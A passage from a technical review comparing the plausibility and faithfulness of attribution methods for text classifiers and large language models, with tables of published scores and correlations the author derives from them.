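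Even so, plausibility and faithfulness sometimes differed within a single explanation. In an abusive tweet that the classifier labelled correctly, Sampling-and-Occlusion gave scores of 0.26 and 0.29 to two obscene words. Both words looked like good reasons for the label, but deleting the first slightly raised the label's probability, while deleting the second lowered it by 0.13.

### Models trained to attend to the marked words

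Mathew and colleagues trained some of their models on human rationales. In the recurrent network, this made attention more plausible, raising its AUPRC from 0.643 to 0.841, but comprehensiveness barely changed, from 0.278 to 0.281, and sufficiency got slightly worse. In BERT, the same kind of training made attention less plausible, lowering its AUPRC from 0.778 to 0.626.

Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, had more success with BERT by training a single attention head in the eighth layer. This raised IOU F1, a plausibility score, to 0.539, from 0.130 for attention in the ordinary BERT model. Faithfulness did not change consistently, as comprehensiveness got slightly worse (from 0.447 to 0.417) and sufficiency improved (from 0.057 to −0.013).

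Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, compared about ten such models on HateXplain and a similar number on a Portuguese dataset, using attention as the only attribution method. They scaled down each word's embedding in proportion to its attention score instead of deleting words. Across models, the Pearson correlation between AUPRC and this version of comprehensiveness was −0.28 on the English posts and −0.12 on the Portuguese ones. The correlation with sufficiency was 0.57 on the English posts and −0.11 on the Portuguese ones. Lower sufficiency is better, so the 0.57 means that the more plausible models tended to be less faithful. With ten models, a correlation must be above about 0.63 or below about −0.63 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and none of these is.

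## Larger comparisons of attribution methods on trained text classifiers

After ERASER, which covered only three attribution methods, researchers compared six or more on the same classifiers. In these comparisons, the more plausible methods usually got better faithfulness scores too, whereas plausibility and comprehensiveness conflicted on most of ERASER's datasets. Their results differ, however, on which methods are good.

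### Nine variants on three architectures

Atanasova and colleagues trained BERT (which they call the Transformer), an LSTM, and a convolutional network (CNN), which looks at short windows of neighbouring words. They trained each classifier separately on e-SNLI's sentence pairs, the film reviews that ERASER also uses, and tweets with positive, negative or neutral sentiment. Each time, they trained from five random starting points and averaged the results.

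They tested LIME, occlusion, Shapley sampling and three gradient methods: plain gradients (saliency), input×gradient and guided backpropagation. The mean and L2 versions of each gradient method bring the total to nine variants. The tables give MAP for plausibility and, for faithfulness, the area under the masking curve, called the masking score below. These are the results for the Transformer on e-SNLI:

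| Variant | MAP (higher is better) | Masking score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Input×gradient, L2 | 0.624 | 37.05 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.615 | 38.01 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.615 | 38.01 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.614 | 37.98 |
| Occlusion | 0.537 | 55.24 |
| Shapley sampling | 0.511 | 56.05 |
| LIME | 0.465 | 48.14 |
| Input×gradient, mean | 0.356 | 56.98 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.340 | 53.43 |
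| Random ranking | 0.297 | 56.05 |

The four variants that match the human rationales best also have the four best masking scores, and the rank correlation across all nine variants is 0.76. Shapley sampling has exactly the same masking score and standard deviation as the random ranking, down to the last digit, so its entry may be a misprint. Without Shapley sampling, the correlation is 0.81.

The coefficients below, which do not appear in the paper, come from the same calculation for every classifier and task. A positive coefficient means that more plausible variants tend to have better masking scores. Coefficients marked with an asterisk are based on eight variants instead of nine.

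| | e-SNLI | Film reviews | Tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.88* |
| CNN | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| LSTM | 0.88* | 0.74 | 0.59* |

All nine correlations are positive, with a mean of 0.67. Some variants have almost the same scores, such as saliency and guided backpropagation when both use the L2 norm, and these near-duplicates could inflate the agreement. Keeping only five clearly different variants (LIME, occlusion, Shapley sampling, averaged saliency and input×gradient with the L2 norm) gives a mean of 0.70, so the near-duplicates do not explain the result.

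The same variant ranks first on both scores in only three of the nine cases, but in eight of them the most plausible variant has a masking score within 3 points of the best one. The exception is the CNN on film reviews, where LIME has the highest MAP (0.125) but a masking score of 59.09, compared with 49.04 for the best variant and 49.26 for a random ranking.

That case also has the lowest correlation, 0.13, which is little evidence about the relation between the two scores. On the film reviews, no variant beats the random masking score by more than 0.22 with either the CNN or the Transformer, and the standard deviations are between about 4 and 14 points. If no ranking finds the words that matter, plausibility has no order of faithfulness to predict. The Transformer's correlation of 0.80 on the same reviews has the same weakness, because it mainly reflects the difference between variants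 near the random level and variants that are worse than random.

Even when the rank correlation is high, a method can score well on plausibility and worse than random on faithfulness. On tweets, Shapley sampling for the CNN has a MAP of 0.789, far above the random level of 0.573, but its masking score of 64.72 is worse than the random 56.45. LIME and occlusion also beat random on MAP and do worse than random on masking. The words these methods highlight look sensible to people, but masking words at random would damage the model's performance more than masking the words they rank highest.

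Atanasova and colleagues also computed MAP for untrained models with random weights. On e-SNLI, saliency scores 0.41 for the untrained LSTM, compared with 0.50 for the trained one and 0.30 for a random ranking. On film reviews, the two LSTMs score 0.106 and 0.108. Almost all of the plausibility on film reviews therefore comes from something other than training, such as the network's design or its initial word vectors.

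### The finding that the two scores are separate

Atanasova and colleagues concluded from a comparison of models that plausibility and faithfulness are separate. The CNN had the best faithfulness scores under seven of the nine variants. They report no correlation across methods.

The table below holds the method fixed, using input×gradient with the L2 norm, and compares the models.

| Task | Model | F1 on the task | MAP | Masking score |
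|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | Transformer | 0.892 | 0.624 | 37.05 |
| | CNN | 0.768 | 0.580 | 31.55 |
| | LSTM | 0.793 | 0.511 | 37.95 |
| Film reviews | Transformer | 0.856 | 0.193 | 50.22 |
| | CNN | 0.773 | 0.113 | 49.20 |
| | LSTM | 0.567 | 0.110 | 36.03 |
| Tweets | Transformer | 0.781 | 0.774 | 37.04 |
| | CNN | 0.730 | 0.774 | 35.86 |
| | LSTM | 0.727 | 0.697 | 36.75 |

The plausibility and faithfulness scores rank the models differently. On e-SNLI, the Transformer matches people best, but the CNN has the best masking score. On film reviews, the LSTM has the lowest MAP but by far the best masking score.

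Part of this gap may come from the masking score itself. The area starts from the model's performance on the full text, so a weak classifier tends to have a smaller area whatever the ranking. The LSTM's F1 on film reviews is 0.567, and always guessing the same class would give about 0.333, so its area could hardly be large. Dividing each area by the starting F1 makes the Transformer and the CNN almost equal on e-SNLI, at 41.5 and 41.1. But subtracting the score of a constant guess first puts the CNN ahead again, at 24.7 to the Transformer's 28.1. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, raise a related objection to studies that compare AOPC scores across models. Comparing methods within one model avoids this problem because every variant starts from the same performance.

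### A faithfulness test based on translations

Deletion tests give the model broken sentences that it never met in training. Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, designed a test that uses only natural sentences. It starts from a principle of Jacovi and Goldberg's: a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. A sentence and its translation are similar inputs for a multilingual model, so a faithful method should give high scores to matching words in both. The test has five steps:

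1. The researchers give an English sentence pair and its translation, for example into German, to the same multilingual classifier.
2. They run the attribution method on both versions, which produces a score for every English word and every German word.
3. An alignment program matches the words of the two versions. For example, it matches "8pm" with "20" and "Uhr".
4. They add up the scores of the German words that match each English word, so "8pm" receives the scores of "20" and "Uhr" combined.
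5. They compute Spearman's rank correlation between the original English scores and these transferred scores, and average it over all sentence pairs and languages.

If $\omega_j$ is the score of word $j$ in the other language and $A(k)$ is the set of words that match English word $k$, the transferred score and the final measure are

$$\bar\omega_k = \sum_{j\in A(k)} \omega_j, \qquad \text{translation score} = \frac{1}{(C-1)\,M}\sum_{c\neq \text{en}}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\rho\bigl(\omega^{(i)}_{\text{en}},\,\bar\omega^{(i)}_{c}\bigr)$$

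where $M$ is the number of sentence pairs and $C$ is the number of languages, including English. Zaman and Belinkov used Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French, and two multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, with three training runs each. As a check, they replaced the word alignments with random ones, and the scores fell almost to zero.

The comparison covers eight methods, five of them with both the mean and the L2 norm, for a total of thirteen variants. The scores below are for attributions that explain the model's top prediction. Layer activation, which the other studies do not include, uses the numbers in a word's embedding as that word's attribution.

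| Variant | MAP | Translation score | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, mean | 0.653 | 0.568 | 0.308 | 0.259 |
| Saliency, L2 | 0.653 | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Guided backpropagation, L2 | 0.653 | 0.566 | 0.316 | 0.264 |
| Input×gradient, L2 | 0.651 | 0.720 | 0.315 | 0.248 |
| Integrated gradients, L2 | 0.633 | 0.610 | 0.310 | 0.267 |
| Occlusion | 0.547 | 0.148 | 0.290 | 0.289 |
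| Shapley sampling | 0.522 | 0.228 | 0.291 | 0.279 |
| Integrated gradients, mean | 0.473 | 0.188 | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Layer activation, L2 | 0.437 | 0.697 | 0.311 | 0.321 |
| Guided backpropagation, mean | 0.413 | 0.003 | 0.285 | 0.274 |
| LIME | 0.407 | 0.042 | 0.297 | 0.289 |
| Input×gradient, mean | 0.395 | 0.059 | 0.295 | 0.281 |
| Layer activation, mean | 0.230 | 0.555 | 0.278 | 0.255 |

Zaman and Belinkov report that different methods perform best for plausibility and for faithfulness. Saliency and guided backpropagation with the L2 norm have the highest MAP, the plausibility measure, while input×gradient with the L2 norm has the highest translation score, a faithfulness measure. But the difference in MAP is only 0.002, so a developer who chose input×gradient would lose almost no plausibility and gain about 0.15 on the translation score. When faithfulness is measured by comprehensiveness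 instead, saliency and guided backpropagation with the L2 norm score highest on both properties.

The rank correlations across the thirteen variants are positive for every faithfulness measure, with lower sufficiency treated as better. These coefficients also come from the published scores and are not in the paper. The last column uses Zaman and Belinkov's second set of attributions, which explain the model's loss (its error relative to the correct label) instead of its top prediction.

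| MAP compared with | Explaining the top prediction | Explaining the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Sufficiency | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| Translation score | 0.57 | 0.61 |

The drop from 0.72 to 0.08 shows that the ranking by comprehensiveness is unstable. The thirteen comprehensiveness scores have a standard deviation of only 0.01, and the sufficiency scores 0.02. Retraining the same model often changes a method's comprehensiveness by 0.01 to 0.03, so noise may account for much of the ranking. The translation scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, and their correlation with MAP barely changes.

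Layer activation is the clearest outlier. With the L2 norm, it ranks ninth of thirteen on MAP (0.437) but second on translation score (0.697). The embedding is the same whichever class the model predicts, so layer activation cannot explain why the model chose one class over another. Its translation score is probably high because a word and its translation tend to have embeddings of similar relative size. An unfaithful method can also have the consistency across translations that a faithful method should have.

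The agreement is stronger without layer activation. Six distinct methods remain after also leaving out guided backpropagation, which duplicates saliency, and keeping only the L2-norm version of each gradient method. Across these six, MAP has a correlation of 0.77 with both comprehensiveness and the translation score, and 0.89 with sufficiency. Adding layer activation with the L2 norm lowers the correlation between MAP and the translation score to 0.46.

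The MAP scores come from English BERT models on e-SNLI, while all the faithfulness scores come from multilingual models on XNLI, a different set of sentence pairs. The correlations therefore compare a method's plausibility on one model with its faithfulness on another. This matters because some methods score differently on different models. For example, Shapley sampling has a translation score of 0.37 on mBERT and 0.08 on XLM-R.

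The translation score also depends on how well the model handles the language. Averaged over all methods, the score was between 0.36 and 0.41 for the four main languages but 0.14 for Thai. Across seven languages, it rose with the model's accuracy (Pearson correlation of 0.83). A low score can therefore occur because the model processes a translation poorly, even if the attribution method is sound.

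### The effect of averaging or taking the L2 norm

In both studies, the rule for turning a word's gradient vector into one score often matters more than the choice of method. The table shows the effect of switching from the mean to the L2 norm. In the faithfulness column, the rows from Atanasova and colleagues give the masking score for the Transformer on e-SNLI (lower is better), and the rows from Zaman and Belinkov give the translation score (higher is better).

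| Study | Method | MAP, mean → L2 | Faithfulness, mean → L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atanasova and colleagues | Input×gradient | 0.356 → 0.624 | 56.98 → 37.05 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.340 → 0.615 | 53.43 → 38.01 |
| | Saliency | 0.614 → 0.615 | 37.98 → 38.01 |
| Zaman and Belinkov | Input×gradient | 0.395 → 0.651 | 0.059 → 0.720 |
| | Integrated gradients | 0.473 → 0.633 | 0.188 → 0.610 |
| | Guided backpropagation | 0.413 → 0.653 | 0.003 → 0.566 |
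| | Layer activation | 0.230 → 0.437 | 0.555 → 0.697 |
| | Saliency | 0.653 → 0.653 | 0.568 → 0.566 |

The L2 norm improves both plausibility and faithfulness for every method except saliency, whose scores hardly change. Zaman and Belinkov explain that their version of saliency takes the absolute value of each gradient entry before averaging, so positive and negative entries cannot cancel out as they can in the other methods.

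This also explains why guided backpropagation matches saliency when both use the L2 norm but is among the worst variants with the mean. Guided backpropagation changes the gradient only at ReLU units. BERT's hidden layers use GELU instead, so on BERT the method gives the ordinary gradient. Averaged guided backpropagation and averaged saliency then differ only in the use of the absolute value.

Averaging sometimes scores better than the L2 norm. For the CNN on film reviews, averaged input×gradient has a slightly higher MAP than the L2 version (0.121 against 0.113), although its masking score is much worse (62.05 against 49.20). In Zaman and Belinkov's attributions for the loss, averaged integrated gradients have the best sufficiency of all thirteen variants, at 0.231, compared with 0.280 for the L2 version. Still, if a study reports poor results for "input×gradient" without saying whether it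 used averaging or the L2 norm, those results may be due to averaging.

### GPT-4 in place of human annotators

In *Does Faithfulness Conflict with Plausibility?*, Lu and Ma (2024) asked whether an attribution method must give up faithfulness to gain plausibility, or vice versa. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, which has the same design but longer pre-training, on film-review sentences (SST-2), requests to a voice assistant (SNIPS) and newsgroup posts. Their six methods were Shapley values, LIME, integrated gradients, input×gradient, raw attention weights and attention rollout, which combines the attention weights of all layers.

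They had no human rationales for most inputs, so they used GPT-4 to generate rationales instead. They gave it each text with its label and asked it to rank the words by their contribution to that label. For the newsgroup posts, which were longer, they asked only for the most influential words. The table shows the faithfulness scores on these posts, including the scores for the words GPT-4 chose.

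| Method | BERT, comprehensiveness | BERT, sufficiency | RoBERTa, comprehensiveness | RoBERTa, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.887 | −0.057 | 0.839 | −0.087 |
| LIME | 0.688 | 0.136 | 0.572 | 0.252 |
| GPT-4 | 0.585 | 0.307 | 0.575 | 0.337 |
| Raw attention | 0.435 | 0.419 | 0.202 | 0.628 |
| Input×gradient | 0.268 | 0.560 | 0.232 | 0.516 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.216 | 0.613 | 0.224 | 0.522 |
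| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.682 | 0.122 | 0.645 |

Shapley values and LIME also agreed most with GPT-4 about which words were most important. Lu and Ma concluded that plausibility and faithfulness can be complementary, and that developers could optimise methods for both.

The evidence for the plausibility half of this result is weak. Every method's full ranking of words correlated only weakly with GPT-4's. The stronger evidence is that Shapley values and LIME shared more than 60% of their top four words with GPT-4 on SST-2 and SNIPS, but these texts were so short that much of that overlap could be expected by chance. The SNIPS requests averaged about 7.4 words, and two random selections of four words from a text of that length would share about 54% of their words. For SST-2, the figure is 54% for the sentences used with BERT and 45% for the slightly longer ones used with RoBERTa.

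Using GPT-4 as a substitute annotator adds another uncertainty, because Lu and Ma compared its rankings with those of only one NLP researcher, and only on SST-2 and SNIPS. Agreement was good, with rank correlations between 0.71 and 0.86 on 74 to 86 texts per model and dataset. Lu and Ma also don't state whether they averaged the gradients or took the L2 norm, so the low scores of the two gradient methods are hard to interpret.

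### Medical coding

Hospitals use standard codes to record diagnoses and procedures. Software can suggest codes from a patient's notes, and a human coder then looks for the evidence in the text. Edin and colleagues tested attribution methods as a way to find that evidence in discharge summaries from a Boston hospital. Most earlier studies had used attention weights without comparing them with anything else, and the team found none that had tested the faithfulness of the explanations.

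They noticed that attention and input×gradient often made different mistakes, and multiplied the two into a new method, AttInGrad. If $A_i$ is the attention weight of token $i$ for a given code, the score is

$$s_i = A_i\cdot\bigl\lVert x_i \odot \nabla_{x_i} f\bigr\rVert_2$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. A token ranks high only if both methods give it weight. AttInGrad was more plausible than each of the nine existing methods they tested, under all five ways of training the model and on every plausibility measure. It was also more faithful than attention. In this case, removing a method's errors improved both scores at once.

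Methods with similar plausibility scores can differ in faithfulness. One comparison tested AttInGrad on a model trained to ignore irrelevant tokens and attention on a model trained with human-marked evidence. The two had about the same F1 score for plausibility, but attention's sufficiency score was twice as high (lower is better). Some of that gap may be due to the different models rather than the methods.

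The measured plausibility of such explanations depends heavily on what counts as a match. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) reports that the best model found at least one correct token in roughly 80% of test cases, though exact matches were much rarer. *Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (2025) scores three coding models on both plausibility and faithfulness and concludes that their rationales do not align with human explanations. When the test required the whole marked passage to match, the plausibility scores were close to zero.

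### Grading exam answers

*根拠箇所に基づく自動採点結果の説明* ("Explaining automated grading through the passages that justify it"; Sato, Funayama and colleagues, 2022) studies models that grade short written answers in Japanese practice exams. Human graders had marked the part of each answer that earned the points. For each of 33 grading criteria, the researchers trained a recurrent network with an attention layer ten times, and they compared attention with three gradient methods.

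They also trained one version of the network to put its attention on the marked words, and another to make its integrated gradients match those words. The plausibility score is F1.

| Method | Trained attention: F1 | Trained attention: comprehensiveness | Trained gradients: F1 | Trained gradients: comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.793 | 0.329 | 0.549 | 0.367 |
| Saliency | 0.642 | 0.282 | 0.672 | 0.328 |
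| Input×gradient | 0.629 | 0.326 | 0.692 | 0.346 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.558 | 0.367 | 0.753 | 0.378 |

With trained attention, attention is the most plausible method. Integrated gradients are the least plausible but the most faithful by comprehensiveness, by sufficiency and by the share of words that must be masked before the predicted grade changes (17%, against 23% for attention). The rank correlation between F1 and comprehensiveness is −0.4. With trained integrated gradients, the correlation is +0.4, and one method is best on both scores. The answers, the human marks and the four methods are the same in both cases, so changing which kind of attribution the model was trained to make convincing was enough to change the sign of the correlation.

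Sato and colleagues looked at individual answers to find out why attention did worse. In one, attention highlighted the passage the graders had marked, but 47% of the words had to be masked before the grade changed. Integrated gradients highlighted words around that passage, and masking 12% of the words was enough to change the grade. They suspect that the model had learned to rely on words that tend to appear near a correct answer. If so, attention highlighted the passage a teacher would want the model to use, while integrated gradients came closer to showing what it did use.

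### Three methods on eight sentiment models

*On the Evaluation of the Plausibility and Faithfulness of Sentiment Analysis Explanations* (El Zini, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) compared LIME, SHAP and anchors on eight sentiment classifiers. An anchor is a small set of words that keeps the prediction the same when random words of the same part of speech replace the other words in the text. Ten data scientists marked the words that carried the sentiment in 1,973 film-review sentences.

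Anchors matched the human marks best on all eight models. To test faithfulness, the researchers gave each model only the selected words and measured how often it still predicted the correct label. LIME did best on all eight, and anchors did worst on six. BERT's accuracy was 92.6% with LIME's words, 87.6% with SHAP's and 67.3% with the anchors. So the most plausible method was usually the least faithful, and ERASER found a similar reversal for attention.

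The length of the selections may explain some of this. An anchor can be a single word. A short selection of obvious sentiment words easily gets high precision against human marks, but gives the model very little text to classify. El Zini and colleagues suggest two other causes: the models had learned from full sentences, and the methods sometimes left out a negation. The human marks were also inconsistent, and in 934 of the sentences the annotators had no marked word in common.

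This faithfulness test also depends on correct labels, so a selection of words that reproduces a wrong prediction counts as a failure. El Zini and colleagues observed that accuracy on LIME's words was often higher than the model's usual accuracy. They had measured the usual accuracy on a different set of reviews, so this comparison is less reliable than the ranking of the three methods.

### Where the studies agree and conflict

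Two of the larger studies, one by Atanasova and colleagues and the other by Zaman and Belinkov, mostly replicate each other. Both scored nine of the same variants for plausibility with BERT on e-SNLI, and their rankings correlate at 0.83. Their faithfulness rankings are also similar, although the models and tests differ. Atanasova and colleagues' masking scores for the Transformer on e-SNLI correlate at 0.70 with Zaman and Belinkov's comprehensiveness scores and at 0.73 with their translation scores. In both studies, gradient methods with the L2 norm score highest on plausibility and on most faithfulness measures.

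Lu and Ma found almost the opposite order, with Shapley values and LIME ahead of the gradient methods on both scores. All three studies suggest that more plausible methods tend to be more faithful, but a developer would choose input×gradient based on the first two and Shapley values based on the third. The studies disagree about LIME partly because they measure faithfulness differently.

ERASER's reversals came mainly from attention, which neither Atanasova and colleagues nor Zaman and Belinkov included, so their positive correlations do not contradict the ERASER result. In Lu and Ma's study, raw attention was in the middle of the faithfulness ranking for BERT and near the bottom for RoBERTa. Sato and colleagues found it about as faithful as input×gradient. Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues (2025) have since built EvalxNLP, a toolkit that computes plausibility and faithfulness scores for eight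 attribution methods on film reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI, but attention is not among the eight.

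## The two scores in large language models

A large language model predicts the next token from all the tokens before it. Unlike the classifiers in the earlier comparisons, it has no output layer with one number per class. Researchers use it as a classifier by prompting it with a text, the permitted labels and an instruction to answer with one of them. They take the label it writes as the prediction.

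An attribution method explains the probability of the model's output word. It scores every token in the prompt, including the instructions, the label names, the quotation marks and the formatting tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. People mark only words in the text being classified, so scores on the rest of the prompt can't match a human rationale, even if they are faithful.

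An extractive self-explanation is a list of input words that a language model outputs when prompted for the reason for its answer. It requires no access to gradients or attention weights, so developers can get one from a proprietary model. But the model generates the list like any other text, by predicting likely tokens, so the list may reflect the reasons people usually give rather than the words that affected the label. The list also has no scores, which makes it harder to use in deletion tests that need a ranking.

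### Human alignment before and after fine-tuning

Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared self-explanations with attention, saliency and input×gradient on e-SNLI, FEVER and MedicalBios, a set of about a hundred short biographies that the model sorts into five medical occupations. They tested Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo, but could compute attributions only for the first three, whose weights are public.

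To measure plausibility, they showed each model the text with its correct label and asked for the $k$ most important words, where $k$ was the number of words annotators had marked. They also took the top $k$ words from each attribution method. In one e-SNLI example, which pairs "Five children playing soccer" with "There are ten children playing", annotators marked "Five" and "ten". GPT-4 Turbo named "children" and "ten", while Llama-3 named "children" and "playing", neither of which was marked.

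The table gives F1 scores as percentages, before and after ten rounds of fine-tuning on the classification task.

| Model | Method | e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Prompting | 40.08 → 35.29 | 26.24 → 26.45 | 44.11 → 45.02 |
| | Attention | 36.26 → 42.14 | 37.23 → 38.64 | 37.36 → 38.29 |
| | Saliency | 46.46 → 49.69 | 37.96 → 40.44 | 40.76 → 46.91 |
| | Input×gradient | 40.45 → 42.70 | 36.36 → 39.21 | 40.10 → 45.38 |
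| Llama-2-7B | Prompting | 45.65 → 44.33 | 20.89 → 20.43 | 49.77 → 50.48 |
| | Attention | 31.65 → 32.90 | 32.16 → 32.94 | 31.79 → 32.33 |
| | Saliency | 34.92 → 46.56 | 30.52 → 38.52 | 36.49 → 34.12 |
| | Input×gradient | 35.43 → 46.38 | 31.01 → 38.05 | 37.84 → 35.35 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompting | 43.07 → 30.03 | 28.76 → 32.58 | 59.99 → 59.76 |
| | Attention | 28.67 → 28.60 | 33.87 → 34.80 | 26.48 → 29.57 |
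| | Saliency | 41.42 → 44.62 | 34.29 → 35.61 | 39.68 → 41.67 |
| | Input×gradient | 44.59 → 49.22 | 35.27 → 36.30 | 45.61 → 46.68 |
| Random words | | 26.54 | 33.90 | 21.97 |

Before fine-tuning, prompting is the most plausible method in four of the nine model-dataset combinations, including all three on MedicalBios. Its largest lead is with Llama-3 on MedicalBios, where it scores 59.99 and input×gradient scores 45.61. After fine-tuning, prompting leads in only two, both on MedicalBios. GPT-4 Turbo's self-explanations score higher on all three datasets (52.53, 43.23 and 60.77) than those of any other model without fine-tuning.

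FEVER is a poor test of self-explanations from the three open models, because they score lower than randomly chosen words both before and after fine-tuning. People marked about a third of the words in FEVER, so a complete list is long, and a model that stops listing words early loses recall.

As the models became more accurate, input×gradient attributions usually moved closer to the human rationales, but prompting attributions usually did not. During fine-tuning on FEVER, the correlation between accuracy and F1 for input×gradient was 0.97 for Mistral, 0.90 for Llama-2 and 0.70 for Llama-3. For prompting, the correlations were −0.06, −0.36 and 0.86 on FEVER, and negative for all three models on e-SNLI. Successive rounds of one training run are not independent, so these correlations are less certain than they look.

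The difference makes sense because an attribution is computed from the classification. When fine-tuning teaches the model to use the right words, the gradients shift towards them. For example, after Llama-2 had trained on labels alone, input×gradient highlighted "dog" and "cat" in one pair, the same words people had marked. The model writes its self-explanation in response to a separate prompt, so training on labels need not improve it. Training on one-word answers may have made Llama-3 worse at following the request for a list, which would explain its 13-point drop on e-SNLI.

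### Flip rates and models near chance accuracy

To measure faithfulness, Fayyaz and colleagues masked the chosen words and counted how often the predicted label changed. For $N$ inputs, with $\hat y(x)$ as the predicted label and $r$ as the chosen words,

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y(x\setminus r)\neq \hat y(x)\bigr]$$

A higher rate is better. Here they explained the predicted label instead of the correct one and kept the inputs the model misclassified. Some earlier work on self-explanations had excluded such inputs, which can remove more than half of a dataset.

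The test fails when a model gives the same answer to almost everything. Before fine-tuning, the three open models were 31%, 38% and 38% accurate on e-SNLI, where guessing among three labels gives about 33%. Llama-2 and Llama-3 answered "entailment" more than 80% of the time. Masking words then rarely changes the prediction, so every explanation gets a flip rate near zero. Even masking every word flipped none of the e-SNLI predictions by Mistral or Llama-2.

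A flip rate above zero can also be misleading. On FEVER, masking random words flipped 12.24% of the untuned Mistral's predictions, but masking all the words flipped only 1.70%. If predictions flipped because the model had lost its evidence, masking every word should have flipped more. The partly masked text must have disturbed the model in some other way, so attention's 15.65% flip rate on the same test is weak evidence of faithfulness.

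Fine-tuning removes most of this problem on e-SNLI. On MedicalBios the models already had accuracies between 83% and 90%, so the results from before fine-tuning are informative too. These are the flip rates, in per cent:

| Model | Words masked | e-SNLI, after | FEVER, after | MedicalBios, before | MedicalBios, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Prompting | 16.33 | 7.33 | 19.27 | 8.85 |
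| | Attention | 43.67 | 11.33 | 24.77 | 12.39 |
| | Saliency | 50.00 | 12.33 | 30.28 | 15.93 |
| | Input×gradient | 41.33 | 11.67 | 28.44 | 16.81 |
| | Random | 27.00 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 2.65 |
| | All | 68.67 | 23.00 | 100.00 | 84.96 |
| Llama-2-7B | Prompting | 33.00 | 8.33 | 20.56 | 14.16 |
| | Attention | 31.33 | 9.00 | 25.23 | 14.16 |
| | Saliency | 46.67 | 12.33 | 37.38 | 16.81 |
| | Input×gradient | 46.00 | 11.33 | 37.38 | 16.81 |
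| | Random | 26.67 | 7.00 | 15.89 | 5.31 |
| | All | 57.33 | 19.33 | 71.03 | 72.57 |
| Llama-3-8B | Prompting | 22.33 | 11.33 | 36.94 | 16.07 |
| | Attention | 29.67 | 11.33 | 21.62 | 10.71 |
| | Saliency | 45.00 | 12.33 | 27.03 | 15.18 |
| | Input×gradient | 46.00 | 14.00 | 28.83 | 18.75 |
| | Random | 28.33 | 8.67 | 4.50 | 0.89 |
| | All | 81.33 | 29.67 | 67.57 | 73.21 |

After fine-tuning, input×gradient flips more predictions than prompting in all nine combinations. The margins are wide on e-SNLI but can be very small on other datasets. For Llama-3 on MedicalBios, the difference of 2.68 percentage points corresponds to about three biographies.

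Plausibility and faithfulness scores mostly agree in the fine-tuned models. The rank correlation between F1 and flip rate across the four methods, calculated here from the published scores, averages 0.77 over the nine combinations and is never negative. In six combinations, the same method ranks first on both scores. The three exceptions are all on MedicalBios, where prompting fine-tuned Llama-2 and Llama-3 produces more plausible words, but input×gradient finds words with a larger effect on the prediction.

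The results are less consistent for the models without fine-tuning. On MedicalBios, the rank correlation is −0.2 for Mistral and −0.3 for Llama-2, because prompting is the most plausible method and the least faithful. For Llama-3 it is +1, and prompting ranks first on both scores.

During fine-tuning, flip rates rose with accuracy on e-SNLI (correlations of 0.53 to 0.68) but fell as accuracy rose on MedicalBios (correlations of −0.60 to −0.91). Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuned models had learned additional cues, so they could still classify a biography that was missing a few words. A lower flip rate after fine-tuning therefore does not necessarily mean that the explanation got worse.

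### Self-explanations that pass the masking test

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, reached the opposite conclusion on faithfulness. The 2026 revision of their study covers Gemma3, Llama3, Qwen3 and Mistral on classifying sentiment, detecting forced labour and checking claims about climate change. They used kappa to measure how well self-explanations and attributions agreed with human rationales. They also ran the masking test on the sentiment and forced-labour tasks, where self-explanations and human rationales did better than attributions.

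The attributions put much of their weight on formatting and other structural tokens. A language model may need these tokens to identify where a text ends and what kind of answer to give, so the weight is not necessarily a mistake. But the tokens are present whichever label is correct, and people never mark them as reasons.

In *Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2024) tested two Gemma models and Llama 3 on 200 titles of food recalls, which the models sorted by type of hazard, and on 200 excerpts from film reviews. On average, self-explanations correlated better with human annotations than the gradient and attention methods did, but those methods were no more faithful than the self-explanations.

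They found no clear connection between the two scores. On the food recalls, the most faithful explanations were self-explanations, human marks and the inverted gradient. The inverted gradient is their own method, which estimates how the input would have to change to produce a given change in the output. It had no clear correlation with the human marks. However, the models performed poorly on this task, with F1 scores between 0.30 and 0.36.

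The masking test by Randl and colleagues also shows how much a flip rate can depend on the model's response to an empty text. When they masked a whole food-recall title, Gemma-2B always answered "biological", so the 30% of titles it had originally put in that class could never flip. Llama 3 replied in 83% of cases that the text was missing. These replies count as flips, but they show only that the model detected the masking.

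Randl and colleagues think that self-explanations score well on faithfulness because they imitate human explanations, which also score well. The model may therefore name the right words without any insight into its own processing. Their later study, *Mind the Gap* (Randl et al., 2025), calls these word lists the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data. It tested models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and again found self-explanations plausible but not fully faithful.

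### Possible causes of the disagreement

The two main studies differ in almost every part of the masking test:

| | Fayyaz and colleagues | Brandl and Eberle |
|---|---|---|
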